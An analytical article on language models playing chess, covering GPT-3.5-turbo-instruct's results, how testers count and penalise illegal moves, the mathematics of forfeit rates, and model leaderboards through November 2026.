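The header makes the answer even harder to interpret. Both of Acher's headers contain the line `[Result "1-0"]`, which means that White won. A model playing Black is therefore continuing a game already listed as a Black loss. Repeating the games with a header that gives Black the win would show how much this matters.

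Carlini's test used a header declaring a draw, and Carlini saw no invalid move in at least a few thousand. At Acher's overall failure rate of 0.3%, which includes "1-0" answers, 3,000 moves should contain about nine failures, but at the rate of illegal moves alone they should contain at most one. The two results are consistent if the "1-0" answers depend on the header, although the two programs may also have treated such answers differently.

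An unfinished promotion such as "gxh8=" lacks only the letter for the new piece, which is almost always a queen. Acher found that allowing longer answers didn't help much. A program could add the "Q", but Acher decided against this for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct because the test would then measure a corrected model. Acher did add it for GPT-4, because the failure rate would otherwise have been much higher. The comparison between GPT-4's 32% and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's 16% therefore favors GPT-4.

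The comments all begin with a brace, which opens a comment in PGN. After the brace, one has "[%clk", the tag online chess sites use for the time left on a player's clock, and another has "(Leko-G", apparently a reference to a game by the grandmaster Peter Leko. Both are normal in annotated game records.

The remaining six answers named illegal moves, in 1.4% of the games against Stockfish. Acher examined eight illegal moves by hand, apparently these six and the two from the random openings. In three cases, the piece was pinned against its king. In three more, a piece jumped over another. In one, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour, and in another, at move 174 of the longest game, a pawn moved to a square it could not reach.

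GPT-4's total failure rate per move, counting both illegal moves and malformed answers, was about twice that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Against Stockfish, GPT-4 made an illegal move about once every 160 moves and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct about once every 3,800, so the gap in illegal moves alone was roughly 25-fold.

The opponent can affect how often a game contains a failed answer. Against the random mover, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made no illegal moves, but 26% of its games contained a failed answer, compared with 16% against Stockfish. Most of the failures were pawn promotions missing the letter for the new piece, and a player who is winning easily promotes more pawns. The model won 44 of the 45 games without a failure and drew the other by repetition, a score of 99%, which falls to 73% if the failed games are counted as losses.

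### Temperature, headers and random openings

Acher played about 101 of the 439 Stockfish games at temperature 0.8. A failed answer occurred in 29 of these games (29%), compared with 41 of the 338 games at temperature 0 (12%). *Debunking the Chessboard* describes this increase as slight, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The rating also fell from 1742 to 1519, with failed games counted as losses.

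Some of the extra failures may be indirect. With more randomness, the model plays worse moves and reaches more lost positions, where it tends to answer "1-0".

One theory on Twitter was that Carlsen's name in the header made the model play well. Acher tested this with a header for an ordinary tournament in Rennes between two made-up players, "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2737 and 2612. The model's rating hardly changed, at 1752 with the new header and 1742 with the original. This shows that the exact names are unimportant, but both headers describe very strong players, so the test doesn't show what a header for two beginners would do.

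Games with the altered header failed more often. Acher used that header only at temperature 0, where 19 of 99 games failed, compared with 22 of 239 with the original header. In 16 of the 19, the failure was the answer "1-0", which the model gave almost only when playing Black. A larger share of Black games in the altered set could therefore explain the difference, and Acher may still be right that the header has no significant effect on legality.

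Acher used random openings to test whether the model relied on memorised positions from its training data. If it did, it should fail in games with unusual openings. An experiment reported on Twitter had suggested that it failed in such games, but its author later withdrew the claim. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves and then let the model play Stockfish. Only two games (3%) contained an illegal move. Acher did not calculate a rating because the random moves usually left one side with a clear advantage.

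An absurd move history may harm the quality of the model's moves more than their legality. Carlini gave the model chess puzzles from real games, in two versions. One included the moves the players had actually made, and the other reached the same position through legal but absurd moves, such as giving away a queen for nothing. The model solved only about half as many puzzles after the absurd moves. Carlini suggests that the model may predict weaker moves because the record looks like a game between weak players, or that the odd moves may disrupt its internal tracking of the board.

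This result is also evidence against a popular suspicion that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. An engine that receives the current position should not play worse because of how the position arose, and it would not jump a queen over another piece.

### Why did the chat models play worse?

GPT-4 was weaker at chess even though it was the newer and generally more capable model. Slatton blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. OpenAI uses it as part of turning a text predictor into a chat assistant. Acher agreed that chat tuning was probably the main reason and called the results the first solid evidence that this tuning makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem.

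Acher's comparison is limited evidence about how chat tuning affects chess play, because the models differ in much more than chat tuning. Acher acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct compared. The prompts differed too, since only the completion models received an ordinary game record. And text-davinci-003, a completion model, did at least as badly as the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo, so avoiding chat tuning was not enough to make a model good at chess.

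#### Training data

In December 2023, OpenAI disclosed in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, and only games with players rated 1800 or higher. The appendix does not give the number of games.

Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained a model with 50 million parameters only on game records. After one day of training on four graphics cards, it had a rating of about 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Another model reached 1500 after a few more days. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games for memorisation and found that by the tenth move, none matched any game in the training data.

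Karvonen also tested whether the network represents the board internally, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. Probes on the version trained with Stockfish games correctly identified the contents of 99.2% of squares, although the model had only seen lists of moves. This helps explain how a text predictor can keep its moves legal late in a game that nobody has played before.

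The choice of training games also affects playing strength. In one of Karvonen's data sets, full-strength Stockfish played White in every game. Junkin and Nathanson tested a Karvonen model trained on such games and estimated its rating at 2000 as White, but it lost every game as Black.

Training data is therefore a good explanation for why some models play chess and others don't. It is a weaker explanation for why GPT-4 played worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would have to have seen more or better games, but OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said whether the other model did. A reply in Slatton's thread pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public evaluations six months earlier, but this doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model for chess.

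#### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models, ranging from a small Llama (one of Meta's open models) to OpenAI's GPT models, against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), the results were mostly as poor as expected, with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the one surprise. Dynomight gave OpenAI's models up to ten attempts at a legal move and picked a legal move at random if they all failed, so for these models the test mainly measured how good the moves were.

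Dynomight proposed four explanations, which a forum post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists:

- Large enough base models (models before any tuning for instructions or chat) can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games.
- Something about the architecture of particular models makes the difference.
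- Different types of training data compete with each other, so the share of chess in the data matters.

According to the same post, the base and chat versions differed much less in other companies' model families. This is only weak evidence against the idea that tuning destroys the ability to play chess, because those models played badly even before tuning.

Small details of the prompt also had large effects. Dynomight found that the open models played much worse if the game record ended with a space. A tokenizer usually attaches a space to the beginning of the next word, so a trailing space produces a token sequence that rarely occurs in training.

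A week later, Dynomight published a second set of experiments, aimed at improving the chess of GPT-4o, a chat model. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, writes that the two changes that helped most were putting three examples in the prompt, each with a game so far and a valid next move, and having the model repeat the whole game before adding its move. With enough work on the prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

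Repeating the game probably helps because the text just before the model's new move is then a list of moves in PGN, much as it would be for a completion model. Dynomight similarly theorizes that a completion model naturally produces good next moves, and that recasting the task as a conversation makes the results much worse.

Other results also suggest that the prompt affects how well the models play. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* observes that ChatGPT was famous for absurd illegal moves in comedy videos, but played at a rating of around 1000 when prompted correctly. Acher's GPT-4, which received the moves of the whole game, won nearly every game it played legally against the random mover. GPT-4o, which did not see the earlier moves in the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, mostly drew. These are different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed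 to the prompt alone.

GPT-4o's chess ability probably came from its training data, and chat tuning probably made it harder to reach rather than erasing it, since three examples and a repeated move list brought most of it back. Willison similarly uses OpenAI's statement about GPT-4's data to explain why no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess.

It is still unclear whether chat tuning permanently harms a model's chess. GPT-4o only came close to matching the older completion model at chess, even though it was more capable in most other ways. A clean test would give the same game records to one OpenAI model before and after chat tuning, but neither Acher nor Dynomight had both versions of a model.

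## What counts as an illegal move, and what does it cost?

In Acher's tests, models lost games for illegal king moves, unfinished promotions, and the answers "1-0" and "Checkmate!". These failures do not all point to the same weakness, and another tester might have accepted some of them. How often a model loses by breaking the rules depends on what testers count as a failure and how many failures they allow.

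### Kinds of failed answer

| Answer | Example | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No readable move | "Checkmate!" | Format |
| A legal move, badly written | `e7e8` for a promotion, without the new piece | Format |
| A wrong command | Asking for the board with a command the harness does not have | Format |
| A resignation | "1-0" from Black | Nothing, if the protocol allows it |
| A move with no piece to make it | Moving from an empty square | Tracking the position |
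| A move that piece can never make | A bishop moves straight up a file | Knowing the rules |
| A move the other pieces rule out | A rook goes from a8 to a6 through a pawn on a7 | Tracking the position |
| A move that leaves the king in check | A pinned knight moves away | Either, or checking the enemy's replies |

Unreadable answers, badly written moves and wrong commands are malformed, and they are weak evidence of how well a model plays chess. The number a tester finds depends partly on the harness. Saplin, who created the LLM CHESS project, at first accepted only exact command names. This worked well with OpenAI's models but not with some that Saplin added later, so Saplin rewrote the harness to search each reply for a command. Such a change can lower a model's failure rate even though the model stays the same.

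Some badly written moves are harder to classify. If a model writes "Ne2" when two of its knights can go there, it may have left out a letter or wrongly treated one of the knights as pinned.

Resignation is a normal way to lose. Under the current Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), a player who resigns loses unless the opponent could not possibly give checkmate, in which case the game is a draw. If a harness has no way to accept a resignation, it will record a failed answer instead, which raises the model's illegal move rate even though the model loses either way. Models sometimes resign when they shouldn't, and *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (Chess.com, 2025) mentions their "absurd resignations". Resigning a good position is a mistake of judgement, so it should count against the model's estimated playing strength.

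The remaining answers in the table are illegal moves. A tester who uses UCI notation, which names the starting square, could sort them automatically by running these checks in order:

1. Does the starting square hold one of the player's own pieces?
2. Is there any position in which that kind of piece could make this move?
3. Do the other pieces on the board allow it?
4. Is the player's own king safe afterwards?

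The harness classifies each illegal move by the first check it fails. Castling and en passant need an extra check because they depend on earlier moves. A move written in standard algebraic notation (SAN) may not specify which rook or knight to move.

Kolasani and colleagues give an example error message for the illegal answer `d5e4`. Black had a pawn on d5, and e4 was empty. Pawns can move diagonally only to capture, so this answer fails at the third check. The model may have misapplied the rule for pawns, or it may have been wrong about what was on e4. A single answer isn't enough to tell which, but a large sample could be. If a model often moves bishops like rooks, it has a problem with the rules. If nearly all its illegal moves would be legal with one piece removed or added, it is more likely to be losing track of the board. Acher examined eight illegal moves by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct,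 and at most one seems to come from not knowing how a piece moves.

### What testers do next

The simplest policy is to end the game at the first failure. CodinGame, a programming contest site, does this in its chess contest, where a program loses if it attempts an illegal move or doesn't answer in time. That is reasonable for ordinary programs, which can avoid illegal moves entirely. Acher applied nearly the same rule to language models.

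Most later tests allow retries. ChessBench LLM tells the model that its move was illegal and lets it try once more. A second illegal move forfeits the game "as per FIDE rules". FIDE counts illegal moves over the whole game, but the site does not specify whether its own count restarts each turn. In ten consecutive forfeited games from 3 December 2025 in the site's game log, the two players together always made two or three illegal moves. This fits a whole-game count, with two by the loser and at most one by the winner. But all ten games ended by move 9, so the totals might be the same if the count restarted each turn.

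Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where models play games against each other, is more lenient. At its first chess tournament, in August 2025, a model had four attempts at each move and lost the game if the fourth failed, according to Chess.com's *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. The organisers, quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, describe the games as text only, with no tools or move validation, so a model couldn't check a move before submitting it.

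A Kaggle template for building game harnesses has a separate retry message for moves that the program can read but that are illegal. The message starts with the rejected move and deliberately leaves out the rest of the model's previous response. A harness built this way could easily report illegal moves and unreadable answers separately, which few tests do.

LLM CHESS allows a model ten exchanges per move and three attempts in each. A model could therefore fail twice in every exchange, 20 times in all, and still complete its move. Saplin's project page gives a stricter limit of three mistakes for the whole move. After an illegal move, the model receives an error message with the rejected move and the position in FEN, even if the test otherwise shows it a drawing of the board. Kolasani and colleagues found that, in games against a random mover, failures to follow the protocol, including illegal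 moves, ended 71.9% of those played by non-reasoning models and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models.

Testers can also repair an answer, replace it, or discard the game. Acher repaired GPT-4's promotions. Dynomight substituted random moves, which avoids forfeits, but random moves are often blunders, so illegal moves still lower the rating.

Discarding games is safe only if they would have had similar results to the rest. Kolasani and colleagues discard games with timeouts and similar technical errors when the opponent is the random mover, but not when it is Dragon. Discarding games because of illegal or malformed answers can be badly misleading. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct mostly answered "1-0" in lost positions, so leaving out those games raises its rating by removing probable losses.

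| Test | Failures allowed | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| CodinGame | None | Loss |
| Acher | None, apart from repaired promotions for GPT-4 | Loss |
| ChessBench LLM | One, probably per game | Loss |
| Kaggle Game Arena, August 2025 | Three per move | Loss |
| LLM CHESS (paper) | Two per exchange, with ten exchanges per move | Loss |
| Dynomight, for OpenAI's models | Nine per move | Random legal move |
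| FIDE | One per game | Loss, or occasionally a draw |

### FIDE's rule

FIDE's current Laws of Chess have applied since January 2023, and ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) mentions no change to them. Under Article 7.5, a player completes an illegal move by pressing the clock. Once someone notices, the players return to the position before the illegal move, and the offender must make a legal move with the same piece if possible. For a first offence, the arbiter gives the opponent two extra minutes. For a second, the arbiter declares the game lost for the offender, or drawn if the opponent could not checkmate by any series of legal moves.

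FIDE has changed the penalty over time. In an older version of the Laws, the third illegal move lost the game. For rapid and blitz, *Did Anand Promote Illegally vs Kramnik?* quotes an earlier rule under which a single illegal move could lose the game. In blitz, as in standard chess, the second illegal move now loses, but the first gives the opponent one extra minute instead of two.

The Laws also treat errors of format as illegal moves. Pressing the clock without moving counts as one, and so does using two hands to castle. If a player leaves a pawn on the last rank without promoting it, the move is illegal, but the pawn becomes a queen and the game goes on. Testers could sensibly do the same, completing an unfinished promotion but still recording the error.

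ChessBench LLM uses FIDE's limit of two illegal moves, but little else is the same. Its models have no clock, and a model that retries may move a different piece. People can also put a piece on an illegal square, notice the mistake and take it back before pressing the clock. A reasoning model can similarly consider illegal moves in its chain of thought without penalty. A completion model can't correct itself this way, because the first move it writes is its answer.

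### From moves to games

The illegal move rate is the share of a model's attempted moves that fail, and the illegal game rate is the share of its games with at least one failure. Suppose that each move fails with probability h, independently of the others. The chance that n moves all succeed is (1 − h)^n, so the illegal game rate is

```
f = 1 − (1 − h)^n
```

If 99.5% of moves are legal, the illegal move rate per move, h, is 0.005. The chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one is 0.995^40, or 0.818, so about 18% of games of that length contain an illegal move. Over 80 moves, the share rises to about 33%.

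How many of those games the model forfeits depends on the penalty. If it loses on its second illegal move of the game, the tester has to subtract the chance of exactly one failure as well:

```
1 − (1 − h)^n − n × h × (1 − h)^(n − 1)
```

This gives 1.7%. If the model instead gets one independent retry at every move, it forfeits only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of h², or 0.000025, per move. Over 40 moves this adds up to about 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other rates:

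| Legal moves | Games with an illegal move | Forfeits: second in the game | Forfeits: second at one move | Forfeits: fourth at one move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99.5% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 33% | 6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 55% | 19% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 87% | 60% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 33% | 0.4% |

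At 98% legal moves, a model would forfeit more than half of its games under CodinGame's rule, a fifth under FIDE's and almost none under Kaggle's. Small differences near 100% also matter. On ChessBench LLM in mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had a legal move rate of 99.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort had 98.2%. At 40 moves per game, the formula predicts an illegal move in about 8% of Gemini's games and 52% of Claude's. A model would need a rate of about 99.975% to play 99% of such games without an illegal move.

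If the first illegal move ends the game, each game contains at most one. The illegal game rate therefore equals the illegal move rate times the average number of moves the model attempts per game. This calculation doesn't assume that illegal moves occur independently.

Testers also count attempts differently. ChessBench LLM's legal-move rate includes only the first attempt at each move. A model that plays one legal move and then fails twice at the next scores 50%, although two of its three answers were illegal. GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on the site is 47.8% over 299 games. It lost eight of the ten forfeited games from 3 December, all at move 2.

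### Why failures are not independent

Those eight games are also strong evidence that failures are not independent. GPT-3.5-turbo played both colours against several opponents, and a model that failed at random about half the time would have forfeited some of the games at move 1 or move 3. Elsewhere in the same log, Claude 3 Opus forfeited three games to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all at move 6. The two models probably played the same opening and reached the same difficult position each time, in which case the three games provide little more information than one.

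Retries at the same move are even less independent. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 in the Kaggle tournament, each time by failing four times in a row to give a legal move, and no game lasted more than eight moves. ChessBench LLM gives Kimi K2 a legal rate of 81.5%. At that rate, four failures in a row would happen about once in 850 moves if attempts were independent. The two tests use different prompts, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition came from illegal moves.

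A retry can fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If the model has lost track of where a bishop is, its next move may repeat the error. At temperature 0, the same prompt usually produces the same answer, so retrying without feedback rarely helps. Feedback at least changes the prompt, but a message that the move was illegal doesn't give the bishop's location.

A better formula uses r, the chance that a retry fails given that the first attempt did. With one retry per move, the chance of a forfeit is h × r per move. If 99.5% of first attempts are legal, the chance of a forfeit over 40 moves is the table's 0.1% when retries are independent (r = 0.005), but 9.5% when r = 0.5. Testers who allow retries should publish r, which they could easily calculate from their logs.

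When illegal moves cluster, fewer games contain one, but more games are forfeited under FIDE's limit, which is reached at the second illegal move. Suppose a model plays 1,000 games of 40 moves each and makes 200 illegal moves. If these are independent, about 182 games contain at least one, and the model forfeits the roughly 17 games that contain two or more. If they always come two to a game, only 100 games contain any, but the model forfeits all 100.

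The risk can also change during a game. Late positions are less likely to resemble anything in the training data, and a model that works from a move list has more moves to track. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of its first 40 moves and 2% of later ones. It would make at least one illegal move in 4% of 40-move games and 57% of 80-move games. Its average rate over the long games would be about 1%, and applying the simple formula to that rate would predict failures in 34% of the short games. Reporting the rate separately for different stages of the game would avoid this error.

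### ChessBench's coherence score

The benchmark ChessBench, which is separate from ChessBench LLM, combines both rates into a score called coherence:

```
coherence = share of legal moves × share of games without an illegal move
```

*ChessBench* (2026), in which Anthropic's Claude analyzes the results, reports a top score of 0.915, for GPT-5.4. Neither share can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.915. At most 8.5% of this model's games therefore ended in an illegal move, as the analysis concludes.

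Coherence multiplies the two shares, so it doesn't show which one is low. Suppose one model plays 80% of its games without an illegal move but loses track of the position in the rest, where half of its moves are illegal. It has 90% legal moves and 80% clean games, so its coherence is 0.72. Another model never loses track but has a 1% chance of making an illegal move each turn. In games of 32 moves, it has 99% legal moves and about 73% clean games, so its coherence is also 0.72. Restating the position would help the first model once it loses track, while the second mostly needs a retry.

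Coherence also depends on game length. If 99.5% of moves are legal and failures are independent, coherence is 0.90 for games of 20 moves and 0.67 for games of 80. A model that lasts longer against good opponents can therefore score worse even if its rate of illegal moves is no higher. Publishing the two shares separately, with the average game length, would avoid both problems.

The analysis treats the coherence score as direct evidence that models fail to keep track of the board. This is plausible for many illegal moves, but the score doesn't distinguish between losing track of where a bishop is and misapplying a rule.

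### How often do people make illegal moves?

The same analysis gives a human baseline of about 1.0 for anyone who has learned the rules, child or adult, but provides no data to support it. The figure is probably close to right for experienced players, who can see the board. There seems to be no published rate to check it against, partly because chess sites normally block illegal moves and PGN files leave them out of the move list, so even databases of millions of human games can't be used to calculate one.

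People do make illegal moves in tournaments, which is why FIDE has a penalty. A contributor to the forum thread *Clarification of illegal move (FIDE)* describes a blitz game in which one player left her king in check and her opponent captured it, which is also illegal. As the contributor remembers it, the arbiter ruled that the opponent had not completed the capture because he had not pressed the clock, so she lost. Tournament arbiters' records could provide an actual rate, although they would miss illegal moves that nobody noticed. For models that receive only a list of moves, blindfold games would be a fairer comparison.

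## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 score?

In 2025, most language models still could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. By November 2026, the best had ratings above 2,000 on the Lichess scale, although some of these models scored about a thousand points lower on other leaderboards.

### LLM CHESS in 2025

*LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025, covers more of that year's models than any other test described here. Kolasani and colleagues had more than 50 models each play 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. They chose this opponent because many models did badly against it in early trials. Models could get a list of the legal moves, so they never had to work these out themselves.

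More than ten models scored nothing, often because they could not follow the instructions. The games of the other 44 ended as follows, averaged over 15 reasoning models and 29 others:

| How the game ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed to give a valid command or a legal move | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| The random mover gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
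| The model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

The failures in the first row include malformed answers and wrong commands as well as illegal moves. When the non-reasoning models finished a game, they usually drew, and the random mover checkmated them four times as often as they checkmated it. None of these models scored above 50%.

Only OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 games, in about 20 full moves on average. At low effort it won 27 and drew 3, and its games were about 60% longer. Raising the effort from low to high also improved other models' scores, by up to 20 percentage points. Having several copies of o4-mini propose answers and another copy combine them made less difference.

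The reasoning models also chose better moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a chat model, blundered on 31% of its moves, while o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4%. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

A few of the best models then played the engine Dragon. o3 at low effort earned the highest rating, 758, which is somewhat above the average chess.com user. Kolasani and colleagues did not include o3 at medium effort, the only model with a perfect score, in these matches, and they mention that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher effort. The best models of 2025 may therefore have been stronger than 758.

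The project's online leaderboard, LLM Chess, now combines the games against Dragon with those against the random mover, so it can rate weak models that have never played an engine. A model that has won or lost every game still gets no rating.

### Kaggle's tournament of August 2025

In August 2025, eight models played a knockout tournament on Kaggle Game Arena. All four first-round matches ended 4–0, and illegal moves decided many of the games. According to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, Kimi K2 forfeited every game to o3. In some games it had the pieces on the right squares but got their moves wrong, and in others it had the position wrong. Only the match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus had more checkmates than forfeits, so at most half of the first day's 16 games ended in checkmate.

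The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful" but reported that most of the tournament's games ended in checkmate, so the later rounds must have had fewer illegal moves. o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. It had won its two earlier matches by the same score, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5.

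Four games are too few to rate a model, and Kaggle based its ranking on a separate all-play-all event. Google promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, and the organisers later reported at least 40. The resulting list, which Chessdom published, gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. A player 291 points stronger should score about 84% and win four games in a row about half the time, so the result of the final fits these ratings well.

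Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, rated both players lower, putting o3 at around 1200 and Grok at around 800, according to The Independent. With *LLM CHESS*, there are three estimates for o3 from the same year: 758, 1200 and 1686. They refer to different scales, and Carlsen's is only an impression from watching the games, but a gap of more than 900 points is too large to be explained by scale alone.

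### The standings in November 2026

ChessBench LLM publishes more detail about its ratings than the other leaderboards. These are some of the entries in its standings of 15 November 2026, with the reasoning effort in brackets where the site gives one.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
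| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
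| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

The standings had no entry for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 65-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance. Its 247-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

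The improvement since o3 is much clearer. At these ratings, o3 would score about one point in 190 games against Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if o3's rating were at the top of its interval and Gemini's at the bottom of its own, Gemini should score 93% of the points.

No model released before November 2025 is rated above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the completion model from September 2023. Nineteen entries for newer models are rated higher, and those models all beat it by reasoning before they move. The best version that the site labels "no thinking" is GPT-5.2 at 645, almost 1,000 points below GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

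The amount of reasoning can matter more than the choice of model. Each rating below comes from between 17 and 59 games:

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | – | – | 1430 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |

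A model's effort setting can change its score substantially, so a leaderboard that omits the setting leaves out important information. Gemini 3 Pro gains 1,340 points between medium and high effort. GPT-5.5 gains nothing between low and extra high effort, although the cost of a game rises from at least $0.50 to at least $4.20.

Google's models also lead Kaggle Game Arena. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top in February. Google owns Kaggle, but a home advantage is an unlikely explanation, since Gemini models also lead the other leaderboards. By November there were 39 models in the chess ranking, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives these figures for some of the top ten:

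| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608 to 1687 | 16,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422 to 1496 | 11,455 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400 to 1467 | 6,684 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 1276 to 1347 | 9,176 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275 to 1352 | 2,231 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 | 1206 to 1281 | 13,786 |

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry method, which uses the same formula as Elo but estimates all the ratings at once. The intervals come from repeating the calculation on 500 random resamples of the results. They are much narrower than ChessBench LLM's, and Gemini 4 Carbon's lead here is well beyond what chance would explain. The lowest-rated model has a rating of 0 by definition, so adding a weaker model would raise all the existing ratings.

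One weakness of such rankings is that models tend to play the same moves from game to game. *Game Arena* (2026), which covers ten models as of February, found that all of them favored the Sicilian Defence, so it added a separate test with other openings. If many games follow the same line, the intervals may be too narrow.

Specialised models can be much stronger. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces Queen, which connects a small language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network processes the position, and the language model writes a move and an explanation. Queen reached an estimated 2697 on the Lichess blitz scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Each model's rating comes from only 32 games. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster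 Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) notes that Leela's network alone has a rating of 2987 in the Queen paper, so Queen's strength probably comes more from the engine than from the language model. Novaknown also gives a rating of 514 without the network, after 32 losses in 32 games, but that figure may belong to a separate model, and a player who loses every game has no finite rating.

### Legal moves and good moves

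A model can follow the rules almost perfectly and still play badly. Seven entries in ChessBench LLM's standings have a legal rate of 99.7%, and their ratings range from 1072, for GPT-5.2 at high effort, to 2178, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, if illegal moves are independent, a model should forfeit fewer than 1% of 40-move games under the two-strike rule. Forfeits therefore can't explain GPT-5.2's low rating, which is probably due to weak moves. Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort is rated higher than GPT-5.2, at 1866, although its legal rate is 97.9% and it makes illegal first attempts seven times as often.

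*ChessBench* reports a similar mismatch between rule-following and playing strength. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best coherence score (0.915) but only the fourth-highest rating (1029). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating (1149) with a coherence score of 0.810. The analysis attributes the models' low ratings to losing track of the board, but that can be only part of the explanation if the model that follows the rules best is not the strongest.

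Among models that often break the rules, a low legal rate does go with a low rating. No ChessBench LLM entry with a legal rate below 95% is rated above 649. GPT-4's first attempt is illegal about once in eight moves, so it should reach its second illegal move around move 15. It has played 204 games without a draw, which is very unusual for a weak player that finishes its games. In *LLM CHESS*, non-reasoning models drew 88% of the games they did not lose by breaking the rules. Nearly all of GPT-4's games on ChessBench LLM, including its 96 wins, therefore probably ended in a forfeit by one side. Its rating of 6 mostly reflects how soon it breaks the rules compared with its opponents.

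In Acher's tests, GPT-4 had a rating of 1305 and gave a failed answer only about once in 150 moves. Acher sent the moves one at a time in standard notation, while ChessBench LLM sends the move history, a drawing of the board and the position in FEN, and asks for a move in UCI notation. The two may also have tested different versions of GPT-4, since OpenAI has released more than one.

#### The random mover's 1,458 wins

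The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games on ChessBench LLM, lost 485 and drawn 60. The standings don't separate checkmates from forfeits, but a rough estimate is possible from *LLM CHESS*, where the random mover checkmated non-reasoning models in about 10% of the games they didn't lose by breaking the rules. At that rate, it would have checkmated its opponents about 200 times even if all 2,003 games had been played to the end, so more than 1,250 of its wins probably came from forfeits or other technical losses.

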